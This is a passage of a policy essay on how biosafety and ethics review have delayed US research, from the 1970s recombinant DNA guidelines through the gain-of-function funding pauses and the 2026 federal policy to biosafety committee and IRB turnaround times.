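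In 1979 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied to treat inherited blood disorders by inserting a gene into patients' cells. To avoid biosafety review, he and his collaborators proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan judges that this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. In July 1980 Cline used recombinant DNA after all, on patients in Israel and Italy, without telling them. NIH later terminated several of his grants.

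### Why relaxation took until the end of 1978

The experts at Falmouth judged K-12 harmless in June 1977, but NIH did not issue looser rules until December 22, 1978, 18 months later.

Talbot's chronology shows which steps took up the time. The RAC drafted changes in the spring of 1977, and NIH published them for comment in September and took testimony in December. NIH then held more scientific meetings, on viruses and plant pathogens. In July 1978 it published a second proposal, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. It allowed 60 days for comment and received 170 responses. A public hearing followed in September.

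LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, thinks the main problem in these years may have been the lack of a clear procedure for revising the rules, more than their initial strictness. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he argues that proposals to change the 1976 text could look like attempts to violate it.

Politics probably made NIH more cautious. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and committees heard more than 100 witnesses, though no bill reached the floor of either house. Loosening the rules then would have strengthened the case of anyone who thought NIH was too close to the scientists it funded. Walters suggests that these members of Congress, along with an activist health secretary, may have slowed the revision. Cook-Deegan thinks that if news of the San Francisco breach had come out that spring, it might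 have led to stricter legislation. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time as NIH director from 1976 to 1978.

The 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least dangerous. It also added a procedure for changing the rules, which the earlier version lacked. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. The first revision had taken 30 months, but over the next four years NIH changed the rules about every three months.

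Some scientists still found this too slow. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped organize Asilomar, worried that the RAC was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency. In 1980 and 1981 some of the other organizers proposed abolishing it and making the rules voluntary. Fredrickson kept the committee but loosened the rules further, and by about 1982 local institutions had taken over most of the remaining oversight.

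### The polyoma experiment

The rules also made it harder to gather the evidence that could have justified loosening them. To find out whether bacteria with tumor-virus genes can infect animals, researchers had to make such bacteria, and these experiments were among the most tightly restricted. Fredrickson writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

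Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, led the best-known test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria to see whether the animals became infected. NIH planned to start its "worst case" experiments with tumor viruses in the Maryland trailer in the summer of 1977, a year after the Guidelines took effect, because the P4 laboratory wasn't ready sooner. The results became public in 1979, too late to help with the December 1978 revision.

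Part of the work measured how infectious the viral DNA is without the rest of the virus. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice. The average infective dose by injection was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected. This is reassuring because the feared accident involved bacteria in the human gut. But bare DNA in food is not the same as living bacteria that multiply in the intestine, so the result answers only part of the question.

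The tests with the bacteria themselves are more contested. The environmental magazine Grist, drawing on a critic named Wright, reports that the weakened bacteria did infect some animals, and that NIH still announced in 1979 that such research was "perfectly safe". Grist also quotes a transcript of scientists discussing the test at a meeting. One conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be politically unwise, and another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

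Those infections matter less if the animals were injected with the bacteria than if they swallowed them, because accidental injection is far less likely. Still, "perfectly safe" was too strong a conclusion to draw from one virus in one kind of host. Because the experiment used weakened bacteria, it could help establish that work under the rules was safe, but it gave less evidence about whether scientists needed to use weakened bacteria at all. NIH did not propose a broader program of risk tests until April 1979.

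### How much time the rules cost

Walters writes that Asilomar and the RAC together probably set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most, but he gives no calculation. He knew the system from the inside but also admired it, calling the early RAC an excellent model for introducing a new technology.

The 1974 letter came 53 months before the December 1978 revision, so a three-year setback would mean that about two-thirds of that time was lost. That is hard to believe of the field as a whole, because in those years scientists cloned rat genes, made two human hormones in bacteria and built better vectors. Experiments that the rules put at P1 or P2 with ordinary K-12 presumably lost little time.

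A two-year delay is more plausible for projects that needed mammal DNA. The San Francisco group had to wait for a certified plasmid until April 1977, almost 26 months after Asilomar. But many researchers could do useful work while they waited, which made the delay to their research shorter than the wait itself. Stern notes that methods for reading and synthesizing DNA advanced considerably while recombinant work was on hold. He calls the period to June 1976 a two-year moratorium, which is too strong, since much of the work could resume after Asilomar. The average delay across the field was probably well under two years, though that is a guess.

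Yearly counts of projects or papers would help, but Walters doesn't cite any. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones. The field clearly grew very fast, but these running totals don't show how much of that growth the rules had postponed. Even a jump in the yearly figures after 1978 would be ambiguous, because better vectors and sequencing methods became available around then. Other industrial countries seem to have loosened their rules at roughly the same time, so they make a poor comparison group.

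James Watson judged the rules more harshly, arguing that nobody should write rules about a risk they can't quantify. On that view, even a short delay was a waste. Walters could accept the same number of lost months and still defend the rules, because he thinks caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. The later safety record makes Watson's position look better, but his argument would also have ruled out precautions against a real danger that nobody had yet measured.

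## Local biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) still make most of the decisions under the NIH Guidelines. How long a researcher waits depends partly on the experiment's category and partly on the university, because committees differ in how often they meet and how much they choose to review. There seems to be no national figure for IBC waiting times, and the best data come from a single university.

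### Which experiments have to wait

The current Guidelines from NIH have six categories, with one example of each below:

| Who has to agree | Example |
|---|---|
| The NIH Director and the IBC, before the work starts | Making the 1957 pandemic flu virus resistant to an effective antiviral drug |
| NIH's policy office and the IBC, before the work starts | Cloning the gene for diphtheria toxin |
| The IBC and the trial's other reviewers, before the work starts | Putting a new gene into patients in a clinical trial |
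| The IBC, before the work starts | Making a genetically modified zebrafish |
| The IBC, but the work can start when the researcher files a form | Making a genetically modified mouse that needs only basic precautions |
| Nobody | Buying a genetically modified mouse |

For work that needs the IBC's prior approval, the researcher registers the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host and vector, any foreign protein the team will try to produce, and the planned containment. The committee decides whether the containment is adequate. The researcher files the same form for the modified mouse, but on the day the experiment begins, and the committee reviews it while the work goes on. The wait per review ($w$ in the formula for added time) is therefore zero. The researcher still has to do the paperwork, and the committee may later ask for changes or decide that the experiment needed prior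 approval.

That risk gives universities a reason to check first, which can cancel the time saved. According to the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Registration Process*, researchers there have had to register even exempt work since January 2025, and can't start until the IBC sends a letter confirming the exemption. The university asks for forms 30 days ahead. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* shows that in 2021–22 the Bloomington campus's IBC took a median of 38 to 41 days, depending on the quarter, to determine that a new study was exempt. It's unclear whether researchers had to wait for the answer. If they did, the exemption saved them only about two to three weeks compared with work that needed a committee vote, which took 53 to 59 days.

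### How long the committees take

The same campus's figures for July 2023 to June 2024 are more detailed:

| Submission | Reviewer | Completed | Median days | Mean days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project | Full committee | 10 | 57 | 88 |
| New project | Biosafety officer | 22 | 26 | 36 |
| Change to a project | Full committee | 7 | 39 | 37 |
| Change to a project | Biosafety officer | 189 | 4 | 8 |
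| Renewal with changes | Full committee | 13 | 39 | 58 |
| Renewal with changes | Biosafety officer | 134 | 5 | 11 |

At Indiana University, the ten new projects that went to the full committee took a median of 57 days. The mean was much higher, so a few must have taken several months. But the full committee handled only 30 of the 375 submissions completed that year. A biosafety officer, the staff member in charge of laboratory biosafety, handled the rest. NIH doesn't let one person approve work on the committee's behalf, so the officer's cases presumably didn't need a committee vote under the Guidelines. The average wait across all 375 submissions was about 15 days.

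The committee completed more submissions than it received in both 2021–22 and 2023–24, so overload doesn't seem to explain the longer waits. In 2021–22, new projects took a median of 23 to 34 days to get a first review from the full committee, and roughly another month to get approval. That month includes the time researchers took to answer questions, so the committee was responsible for only part of it.

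The university's IRB was faster. Indiana University reports that the median time to approve a new study that needed the full board was between 14 and 39 days in the first three quarters of 2024–25. One possible reason is that IBCs get less money and staff. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2025) announced a rewrite of the rules and suggested that universities reassess whether their IBCs get the same support as their other review committees. Another possible reason is that a committee with ten new projects a year has little reason to meet often.

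Meeting schedules can account for much of the wait before a first review. The institutional biosafety committee at Iowa State University meets monthly and requires protocols seven business days ahead. A protocol submitted on a random day waits about 15 days on average for the next deadline, then 11 more for the meeting. Those 26 days make up nearly all of the four weeks that the university gives as its average time to approval.

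Other universities publish only advice to applicants. UNC Charlotte's *IBC Review Processes* suggests allowing three to six weeks for work at the middle containment levels, and UMass Dartmouth's *IBC Review Procedures* suggests 10 to 15 working days. UMass Dartmouth also limits the number of items on each agenda, so a project submitted in a busy month could presumably slip to the next meeting.

Few institutions seem to track how long their biosafety committees take to review research. Advarra's *Improving Study Activation Time for Gene Therapy Research* describes a survey in which 88% of respondents with an institutional biosafety committee had no turnaround goal or performance measure for it. Advarra sells review services to research institutions, so it has an interest in making their own committees look badly run, but the finding fits the scarcity of published figures on review times.

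Indiana's numbers allow a rough estimate of the slowdown. If a three-year project waits 57 days once, and the team can fill half of that time with other necessary work, review adds about 29 days, or 2.6%. Most later changes would add little, at a median of four days each. A project that repeatedly needed changes large enough for the full committee would lose more time, but the committee approved only seven such changes that year.

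### What the published minutes add

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) must post the minutes of all meetings held since June 1, 2025. They can post them only after approving the text and removing anything confidential, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), which also reports that NIH now publishes every committee's membership.

Minutes are most useful for showing how often committees meet. Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* list four meetings between July 29, 2025, and January 29, 2026, with gaps of 39 to 90 days. A protocol submitted on a random day in that period would have waited an average of 34 days for the next meeting. Southern Research's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes for July 9, 2026* (2026) show that its committee had last met four weeks earlier, which implies an average wait of two weeks. Researchers who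 time their submissions to the meetings will wait less.

UMBC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes from Quarterly Meeting* (2025) record that by July 2025 all but one of the protocols from the April meeting had been approved. The other was waiting on a facilities requirement. It's debatable whether review caused the delay. The laboratory would have lacked the facilities even without review, but it might have started the work anyway.

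Rosalind Franklin University's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) describe a laboratory that had begun using bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, that weren't in its original application. The reviewer found no significant risk and told the committee no vote was needed, so the laboratory could continue. By contrast, University of Pikeville's *Minutes 16 April 2026* (2026) record a grievance from an applicant who was very dissatisfied with a letter from the committee and called one of its comments "inappropriate". Turnaround times wouldn't capture this kind of friction, though one complaint doesn't show how common it is.

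The minutes have two weaknesses as a source on delay. They can appear late. Butler University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2026) cover a meeting on October 22, 2025, but the university posted them on April 6, 2026, 166 days later. Calculating turnaround also requires the date each application arrived, not just the date of the vote. Researchers could still use minutes from many committees to estimate how often committees meet and ask for changes, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

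### Four reviews of one gene-transfer trial

Trials that put new genes into patients used to need more reviews than almost any other kind of research. According to NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018), a trial then had to complete registration with NIH before enrolling anyone, which included a decision on whether the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee would discuss the protocol in public. It also needed authorization from the FDA and approval from the institutional biosafety committee and institutional review board at the trial site. Each site that joined later needed its own approvals from both local committees.

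Some of these reviews overlapped. IBCs and IRBs both checked consent forms. Gene-transfer researchers had to send protocols, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious side effects to both NIH and the FDA, a requirement in no other area of clinical research. Originally, the FDA was meant to regulate while NIH provided a forum for open discussion. By 2018 NIH thought a public registry of trials and new FDA guidance had made much of this unnecessary. The RAC's review had also not prevented the death of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager in a 1999 gene-transfer trial.

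In 2014 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional protocols. NIH adopted such a system, and very few protocols qualified for review. In April 2019 NIH published the final changes to streamline oversight, which ended the RAC's role in these trials (NIH 2019).

No published study seems to have measured how many days the RAC added. NIH argued that RAC review duplicated other reviews, but a duplicate review doesn't necessarily cause delay. If all four reviews ran side by side, removing one would speed up a trial only if that one was the slowest. If a trial had to finish with the RAC before applying to its IRB, every day of RAC review would have delayed it. Since few protocols went to the RAC in its last years, the 2019 change probably saved more paperwork than time. Any large time saving would have come from the earlier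 decision to review only exceptional cases.

The IBC still has to approve gene-transfer trials, although its oversight now ends after the last participant's final dose. An exception lets a doctor give a single patient an experimental gene therapy under FDA rules without IBC approval. ABSA International (2026), the main association of biosafety professionals, passed on a member's complaint that the exception is too narrow. A hospital still needs IBC approval to give several patients an approved therapy from a batch that missed its manufacturing specification.

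### Replacing a trigger based on technique

Fifty years after NIH made recombinant DNA the trigger for review, the technique is routine and its use is a poor guide to risk. For example, zebrafish and mice may both need only the lowest level of containment, but only the zebrafish need prior approval. An ABSA member pointed out that a mouse can run away, while zebrafish can't survive outside a heated facility. Unmodified pathogens remain outside the Guidelines, however dangerous they are. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) acknowledges that risk does not depend only on the technique.

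Another ABSA member wrote that the scope of the Guidelines is so hard to determine that many IBCs review far more than they need to. Some universities also review unmodified pathogens already. Iowa State, for example, has subcommittees for research that doesn't involve recombinant DNA, so wider federal rules would presumably change less there.

After six listening sessions and more than 200 comments, NIH published its draft replacement on August 19, 2026. The draft relies partly on four risk groups, which rank disease agents by the harm they can do to people. NIH proposes three levels of review:

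| Who has to approve before the work starts | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | New agents with no established containment level; first requests to handle a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent at lower containment |
| The full IBC | Unmodified Risk Group 3 or 4 agents; prions; many genetically modified viruses |
| One or a few IBC members | Unmodified Risk Group 2 agents; genetically modified Risk Group 1 agents; minor changes to approved projects |

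The draft would cut some waits. NIH would publish its decisions to allow lower containment, and other IBCs could then rely on them. One ABSA member complained that institutions currently ask NIH for the same approval repeatedly. IBCs could also lower containment for Risk Group 2 agents without asking NIH.

Today, researchers can start some work as soon as they file a form. The draft has no such category, so all the research it covers would need someone's approval first. ABSA had suggested that institutions might simply register the lowest-risk work, exempt it, or have a biosafety officer review it.

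New projects at Indiana waited a median of 57 days for the full committee and 26 for a biosafety officer. If review by one IBC member takes about as long as review by the officer, a project that moves from the full committee to one member would save about a month. A project that can now start as soon as the committee is notified would lose almost as much. Nobody seems to have counted how many projects would move each way, so it's unclear whether the draft would reduce waiting overall. Universities that already check low-risk work before it starts, as Chattanooga does, would lose little or no time.

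The draft would also add some fixed administrative burdens. An institution could not do any covered research until NIH had approved its written assurance of compliance, which would last up to four years. IBC approvals would expire within three years, and researchers would then have to resubmit the project from scratch.

The comment period described in NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* has closed, but NIH does not appear to have issued the final policy as of early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will probably remain in force until at least mid-2027.

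## Funding pauses and federal review for dangerous pathogen research

A biosafety committee decides what precautions an experiment needs. For a small class of experiments on dangerous pathogens, the US government also decides whether to fund them. Since 2014 it has twice stopped funding such work while officials wrote new rules. The first halt lasted 38 months. The second began in mid-2025 and still seems to be in force, so both have outlasted the seven-month pause of 1974.

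### The October 2014 pause

The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Two laboratories with NIH funding, Ron Fouchier's in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. According to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*, Kawaoka combined a mutated H5N1 protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. Fouchier passed a modified strain from ferret to ferret, and it needed as few as five additional mutations to spread through the air. He called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

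The papers came out in 2012, but the government acted only after unrelated lapses at its own laboratories, including the discovery in 2014 of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus. On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The pause applied whether or not the scientists were trying to strengthen the virus. Work on natural strains could continue unless it was likely to have the same effect.

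According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the agency kept accepting applications, and peer reviewers who spotted such work recorded it in a note that did not affect the score. Program staff then decided whether the pause applied and could help researchers redirect the project to other experiments. NIH handled existing grants case by case but would not provide continuation funding for work under the pause. The government also asked scientists with current funding to stop such work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

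NIH set no end date for the pause. It was to last while the government assessed the risks and benefits and wrote a framework for future decisions, which took until December 2017.

### How many projects it stopped

According to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*, the pause shut off funding for 21 studies. Probably fewer than 21 stood still for the full three years, because agency heads could grant exemptions and NIH could steer researchers to experiments outside the pause. The figure could also understate the pause's effect, since it leaves out anyone who saw the announcement and never applied. When the pause ended, some influenza and MERS studies were still on hold, and the other researchers had to resubmit their proposals. Some of the research was out of date by then.

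A survey by CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 in which researchers added functions to pathogens or removed them. About half had authors with US affiliations, which is roughly 155 US papers a year. If each of the 21 studies would have produced one such paper a year, the pause would have cut US output of these papers by about 14% while it lasted. The percentage cut would be larger for gain-of-function papers alone, since more of the papers were about removing functions. Federally funded work on the most dangerous experiments presumably fell to almost nothing, which was the purpose of the pause.

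This is only a guess at the size of the effect. CSET mapped the field but did not estimate how much the pause set it back, and in *High Risk Research* (2026) the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the research had achieved and how officials review it. Because the pause covered only three groups of viruses, a researcher could compare US papers on flu and coronaviruses with papers on, say, measles, before and after it began. The COVID-19 pandemic would distort the comparison from 2020 onwards, but there would still be two years of data after the pause ended.

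### Laws restricting anthrax and Ebola research

A better measurement exists for an earlier set of restrictions. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to targets in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories held the strain. Morse (2015) explains in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because only laboratories that had shipped or received the bacteria since 1997 had to register.

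The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register before they could possess, use or transfer any "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list. Laboratories also had to submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needed access, and the Attorney General checked them against a list of prohibited categories, such as people with serious criminal convictions. These laws mostly require permission for people and buildings, whereas the 2014 funding pause applied to particular experiments.

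Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared the literature on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws do not cover. After 2002, more papers on the regulated pathogens appeared each year, and more new authors joined the field. Funding grew much faster than the number of papers, so each million dollars bought fewer papers. The figures below are from Morse's summary of the study, except for the last column, which is calculated from them.

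| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole rise. Dividing by that bacterium's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

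Even those figures probably overstate the laws' effect, and Morse cautions against blaming regulation for the whole loss. Funding for anthrax research surged after the attacks, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money tends to publish less per dollar for a while, because it has to build laboratories and train newcomers, and papers appear years after the grants. Some of the money presumably went to vaccines and drugs, which cost a lot and yield few papers. *Klebsiella*, the control organism, had no comparable surge, so the comparison can't correct for this. With one control and two regulated organisms, it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain after such a correction.

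Some of the slowdown clearly comes from the rules. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the study, interviewed scientists in the field. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that all of them complained of the paperwork and that some said their work took twice as long. Laboratories spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, needed about a month to get clearance for its highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new arrivals waited six to nine months to enter even a laboratory one security level lower. The Army adds its own rules to the federal ones, so this may be an extreme case. The extra five to eight months would be 14% to 22% of a three-year contract, though the loss would be smaller if the researcher could do some work outside the laboratory.

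The study's published abstract reports that papers coauthored by US and foreign researchers increased for Ebola and declined only for anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria. Casman had gone further in the interview with Grant, saying that the laws inhibited international collaborations. Authors also left the two regulated fields at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*.

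### Department-level review from 2017

In December 2017 HHS, the health department that includes NIH, replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. The review covered plans to increase the transmissibility or virulence of a pathogen that was already likely to spread uncontrollably and cause severe disease. NIH calls the resulting pathogen an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen".

Peer reviewers at NIH first judged a proposal's scientific merit. If the infectious disease institute wanted to fund it, a committee there decided whether it needed department-level review. If it did, the researchers could go ahead with the review, remove the experiments that had triggered it, or submit a new proposal. If they went ahead, an HHS group weighed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to contain the pathogen, and NIH made the final funding decision.

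GAO reports that HHS had reviewed four projects by July 2025. Three went forward after the researchers changed them or dropped some elements, and HHS did not fund the fourth. By comparison, NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving the agents and toxins covered by separate rules on research that others could misuse.

Federal review may have slowed research even though there were only four reviews in more than seven years. The small number could mean that such experiments are rare or that researchers avoid proposing them. Michael Imperiale, a University of Michigan virologist, told Undark that there have been very few examples and that this suggests such experiments are usually unnecessary. A 2023 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald republished, attributes the short list partly to scientists who shelved proposals for fear of a long review. Both explanations are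 plausible, and the number of reviews is not enough to determine which matters more.

Projects that never reached the department could also be delayed. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had to halt coronavirus or flu research for up to six months during a risk review. Another scientist told the Times that health officials had held a proposal for more than a year while they considered whether it was gain-of-function research. The proposal was to add a mutation to a weakened version of the 2020 coronavirus, although viruses with that mutation were already infecting thousands of people a day. Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, replied that the vetting process hadn't changed since 2017 and that a surge in virology proposals might have made it seem slower.

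### Troy Sutton's bird flu proposal

Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University studied H7N9, a bird flu virus that infected nearly 1,600 people between 2013 and 2017 and killed about 600 of them. The virus was expected to spread poorly between ferrets, but in his laboratory it sometimes passed from one animal to another and picked up mutations as it did. In 2018 he proposed to build viruses with those mutations and test them in ferrets to find out whether the mutations helped the virus spread. His proposal went through the whole review process, but the outcome was not what the rules would suggest.

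After an NIH panel of scientists recommended the project for funding, it became the third that the HHS group had reviewed. The group asked about training, equipment and the screening of workers, and by Sutton's account it was satisfied in February 2020 apart from a few clarifications, which he sent that summer. By then COVID-19 had spread around the world, and politicians were asking whether it had come from a Chinese laboratory with NIH funding. Sutton recalls that his NIH contact phoned to say that the agency wouldn't fund the ferret experiments, and mentioned the controversy in the news. Erbelding instead told the Times that the agency didn't fund them because the proposal needed further review and had arrived near the end of the fiscal year.

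In September 2021 NIH funded a substitute study in which Sutton put the mutations into a weakened virus and studied it in lab dishes. He worked in the same high-security laboratory and found that the mutations changed the virus. He still doesn't know whether they make it more transmissible, which was the original question. Some scientists doubt that the ferret study would have justified its risk, because ferrets are imperfect stand-ins for people and a mutation can have different effects in different strains.

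Sutton told Undark that the review took three years, but the HHS group accounts for at most about two of them. NIH was responsible for the 19 months between the group's favorable answer and the substitute grant. The group didn't reject the ferret study either. It may have affected the outcome mainly because it was still working when the pandemic arrived. If NIH had awarded the grant on the scientific panel's recommendation, Sutton might have finished the experiments, or at least started them, before anyone objected. A formula that counts every lost day equally would miss that effect.

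Approval did not protect another project either. In 2021 the US Agency for International Development announced $125 million for collecting animal viruses around the world. The scientists planned no gain-of-function work, and the agency had approved their safety plan. Two Republican senators demanded that the agency stop the project, and some officials also doubted its value. The agency canceled it in 2023, before any fieldwork had begun.

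Sutton no longer proposes gain-of-function experiments. "The cost of dealing with the regulations is too high," he told the Times, though he supports oversight and had volunteered for a second review.

### The 2025 suspension

The Biden administration issued a broader replacement for the 2017 framework in May 2024, to take effect a year later, but it never operated. In May 2025, just as it was due to begin, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH told researchers in June how it would suspend or terminate projects. News reports put the number of affected projects at about 40, roughly twice as many as in 2014.

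Several experts called the order's wording vague and too broad, and feared it would curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to a summary of reactions by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at the school who has long called for stricter control of dangerous pathogen experiments, cautiously supported the order.

Like the 2014 pause, the suspension had no expiry date. It was to last until the government finished a policy, but the government missed its own target and did not release the policy until July 20, 2026.

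### The July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal money for research with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
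- making it more stable or transmissible, or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an extinct or eradicated agent

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of trade in an important crop. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus and two traits. This policy covers bacteria, fungi, prions, toxins and any other agent that can harm a living thing, but leaves out most purely computational work.

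Research that only might produce one of these outcomes is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and it can get funding after a review. Before applying, the researcher must state in writing whether the proposal falls into either category. If it might, an internal committee of at least five experts helps write a first risk-benefit analysis. If the funding agency is interested, the researcher and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single government-wide body reviews both and recommends whether the agency should fund the project.

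The review body should finish within 90 days of receiving the materials "to the extent practicable". A project is not automatically approved if the deadline passes, so it must keep waiting. The policy doesn't specify whether the 90 days include time researchers spend answering questions. Agency heads can ask for a review to be completed within 30 days, but only for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security.

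The review may add no delay if the agency would have needed those 90 days to decide on the grant anyway. But researchers have to halt a project that is already funded as soon as they see that it might produce one of the seven outcomes. If a three-year project then went through a 90-day review and the team had nothing else useful to do, the project would lose about 8% of its time.

Researchers have a reason to flag doubtful cases, because anyone who fails to recognize and report prohibited research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared harmless. Nobody faces a penalty for flagging too much or reviewing too slowly, so the queue could be far longer than the four proposals HHS reviewed under the old framework.

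As of early December 2026, the new review system doesn't seem to be working yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July 28, keeps the suspended projects on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued their guidance. The review body was due by October 18. The policy sets the guidance deadline at 120 days in one place (November 17, 2026) and 180 days in another (January 16, 2027). NIH is working to the earlier deadline but does not appear to have published any guidance. If it hasn't, researchers whose projects stopped in June 2025 have waited more than 17 months and still can't apply for the review that might let them resume.

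### Too broad or too lax

The American Society for Microbiology called the new categories so broad that shutting down the research in them would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For example, the 2014 pause covered work to adapt the MERS virus to mice. The natural virus doesn't infect small laboratory animals, so scientists have to adapt it before they can test drugs in mice. Doing so changes its host range, the fifth outcome on the list, so whether the ban applies would depend on what a reviewer thinks the adapted virus could do outside the laboratory. Under the policy, reviewers must weigh the benefits of developing treatments, but a researcher can't know in advance how they will do so.

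More generally, according to CSET, the same procedures can strengthen or weaken a pathogen, and scientists often can't predict which. A rule that applies before the experiment will therefore stop some harmless studies and miss some dangerous ones. About a fifth of the papers CSET found relied on serial passage, the method Fouchier used with ferrets, so controls on gene-editing tools wouldn't cover them.

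When the 2024 policy came out, some researchers considered the government too lax about laboratory safety and wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz had earlier called the 2017 framework's principles reasonable but its review process too weak. The HHS review group kept its membership and deliberations secret and covered only government-funded research. In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define its terms more consistently, but the department still had not done so by December 2025. In Senate testimony, however, Wolinetz (2024) called American oversight of pathogen research arguably the most rigorous in the world.

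Some of the two camps' complaints are compatible. Vague definitions can both deter harmless work and let risky work through. Virologists and biosafety experts told the Times that the federal process was too opaque and too slow. Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus because it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would get so little detail about risky projects. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring the review body to publish its recommendations every year, though it doesn't require the body to report how long each one took.

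## How long ethics board review takes

Ethics boards (IRBs) handle far more projects than the federal reviewers of pathogen research. The IRB at Mount Sinai, a hospital and medical school in New York, gave 7,470 approvals in 2025, according to its *IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*. In recent records from four US institutions, minimal-risk studies typically waited one to seven weeks for a decision, and studies that needed a board meeting typically waited three to twelve weeks. In some of these cases, the researchers had the file for at least half of that time.

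### Before submission

Turnaround time doesn't include the time researchers spend preparing a protocol. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that hospitals in a US network that studies genetic medicine took a median of 60 days from starting to write a protocol to submitting it, then waited a median of 32 business days (about 45 calendar days) for approval. The hospitals would have done much of that writing even without a review.

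*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one quality-improvement project at 14 sites. The project already had a protocol, so the time before submission gives a better idea of how long the application itself takes. Local investigators took 45 days on average to submit it, and the boards took 14 to approve it. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions in the regulations caused some of the delay in submitting. If so, turnaround times leave out part of the delay that review causes, though busy investigators may also have put the form off.

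Preparing an application can cause long delays. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their own board, describes a rare-disease study of stored samples that took 2.5 years to get approval. The university required the investigators to use a staff "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft.

### The three tracks

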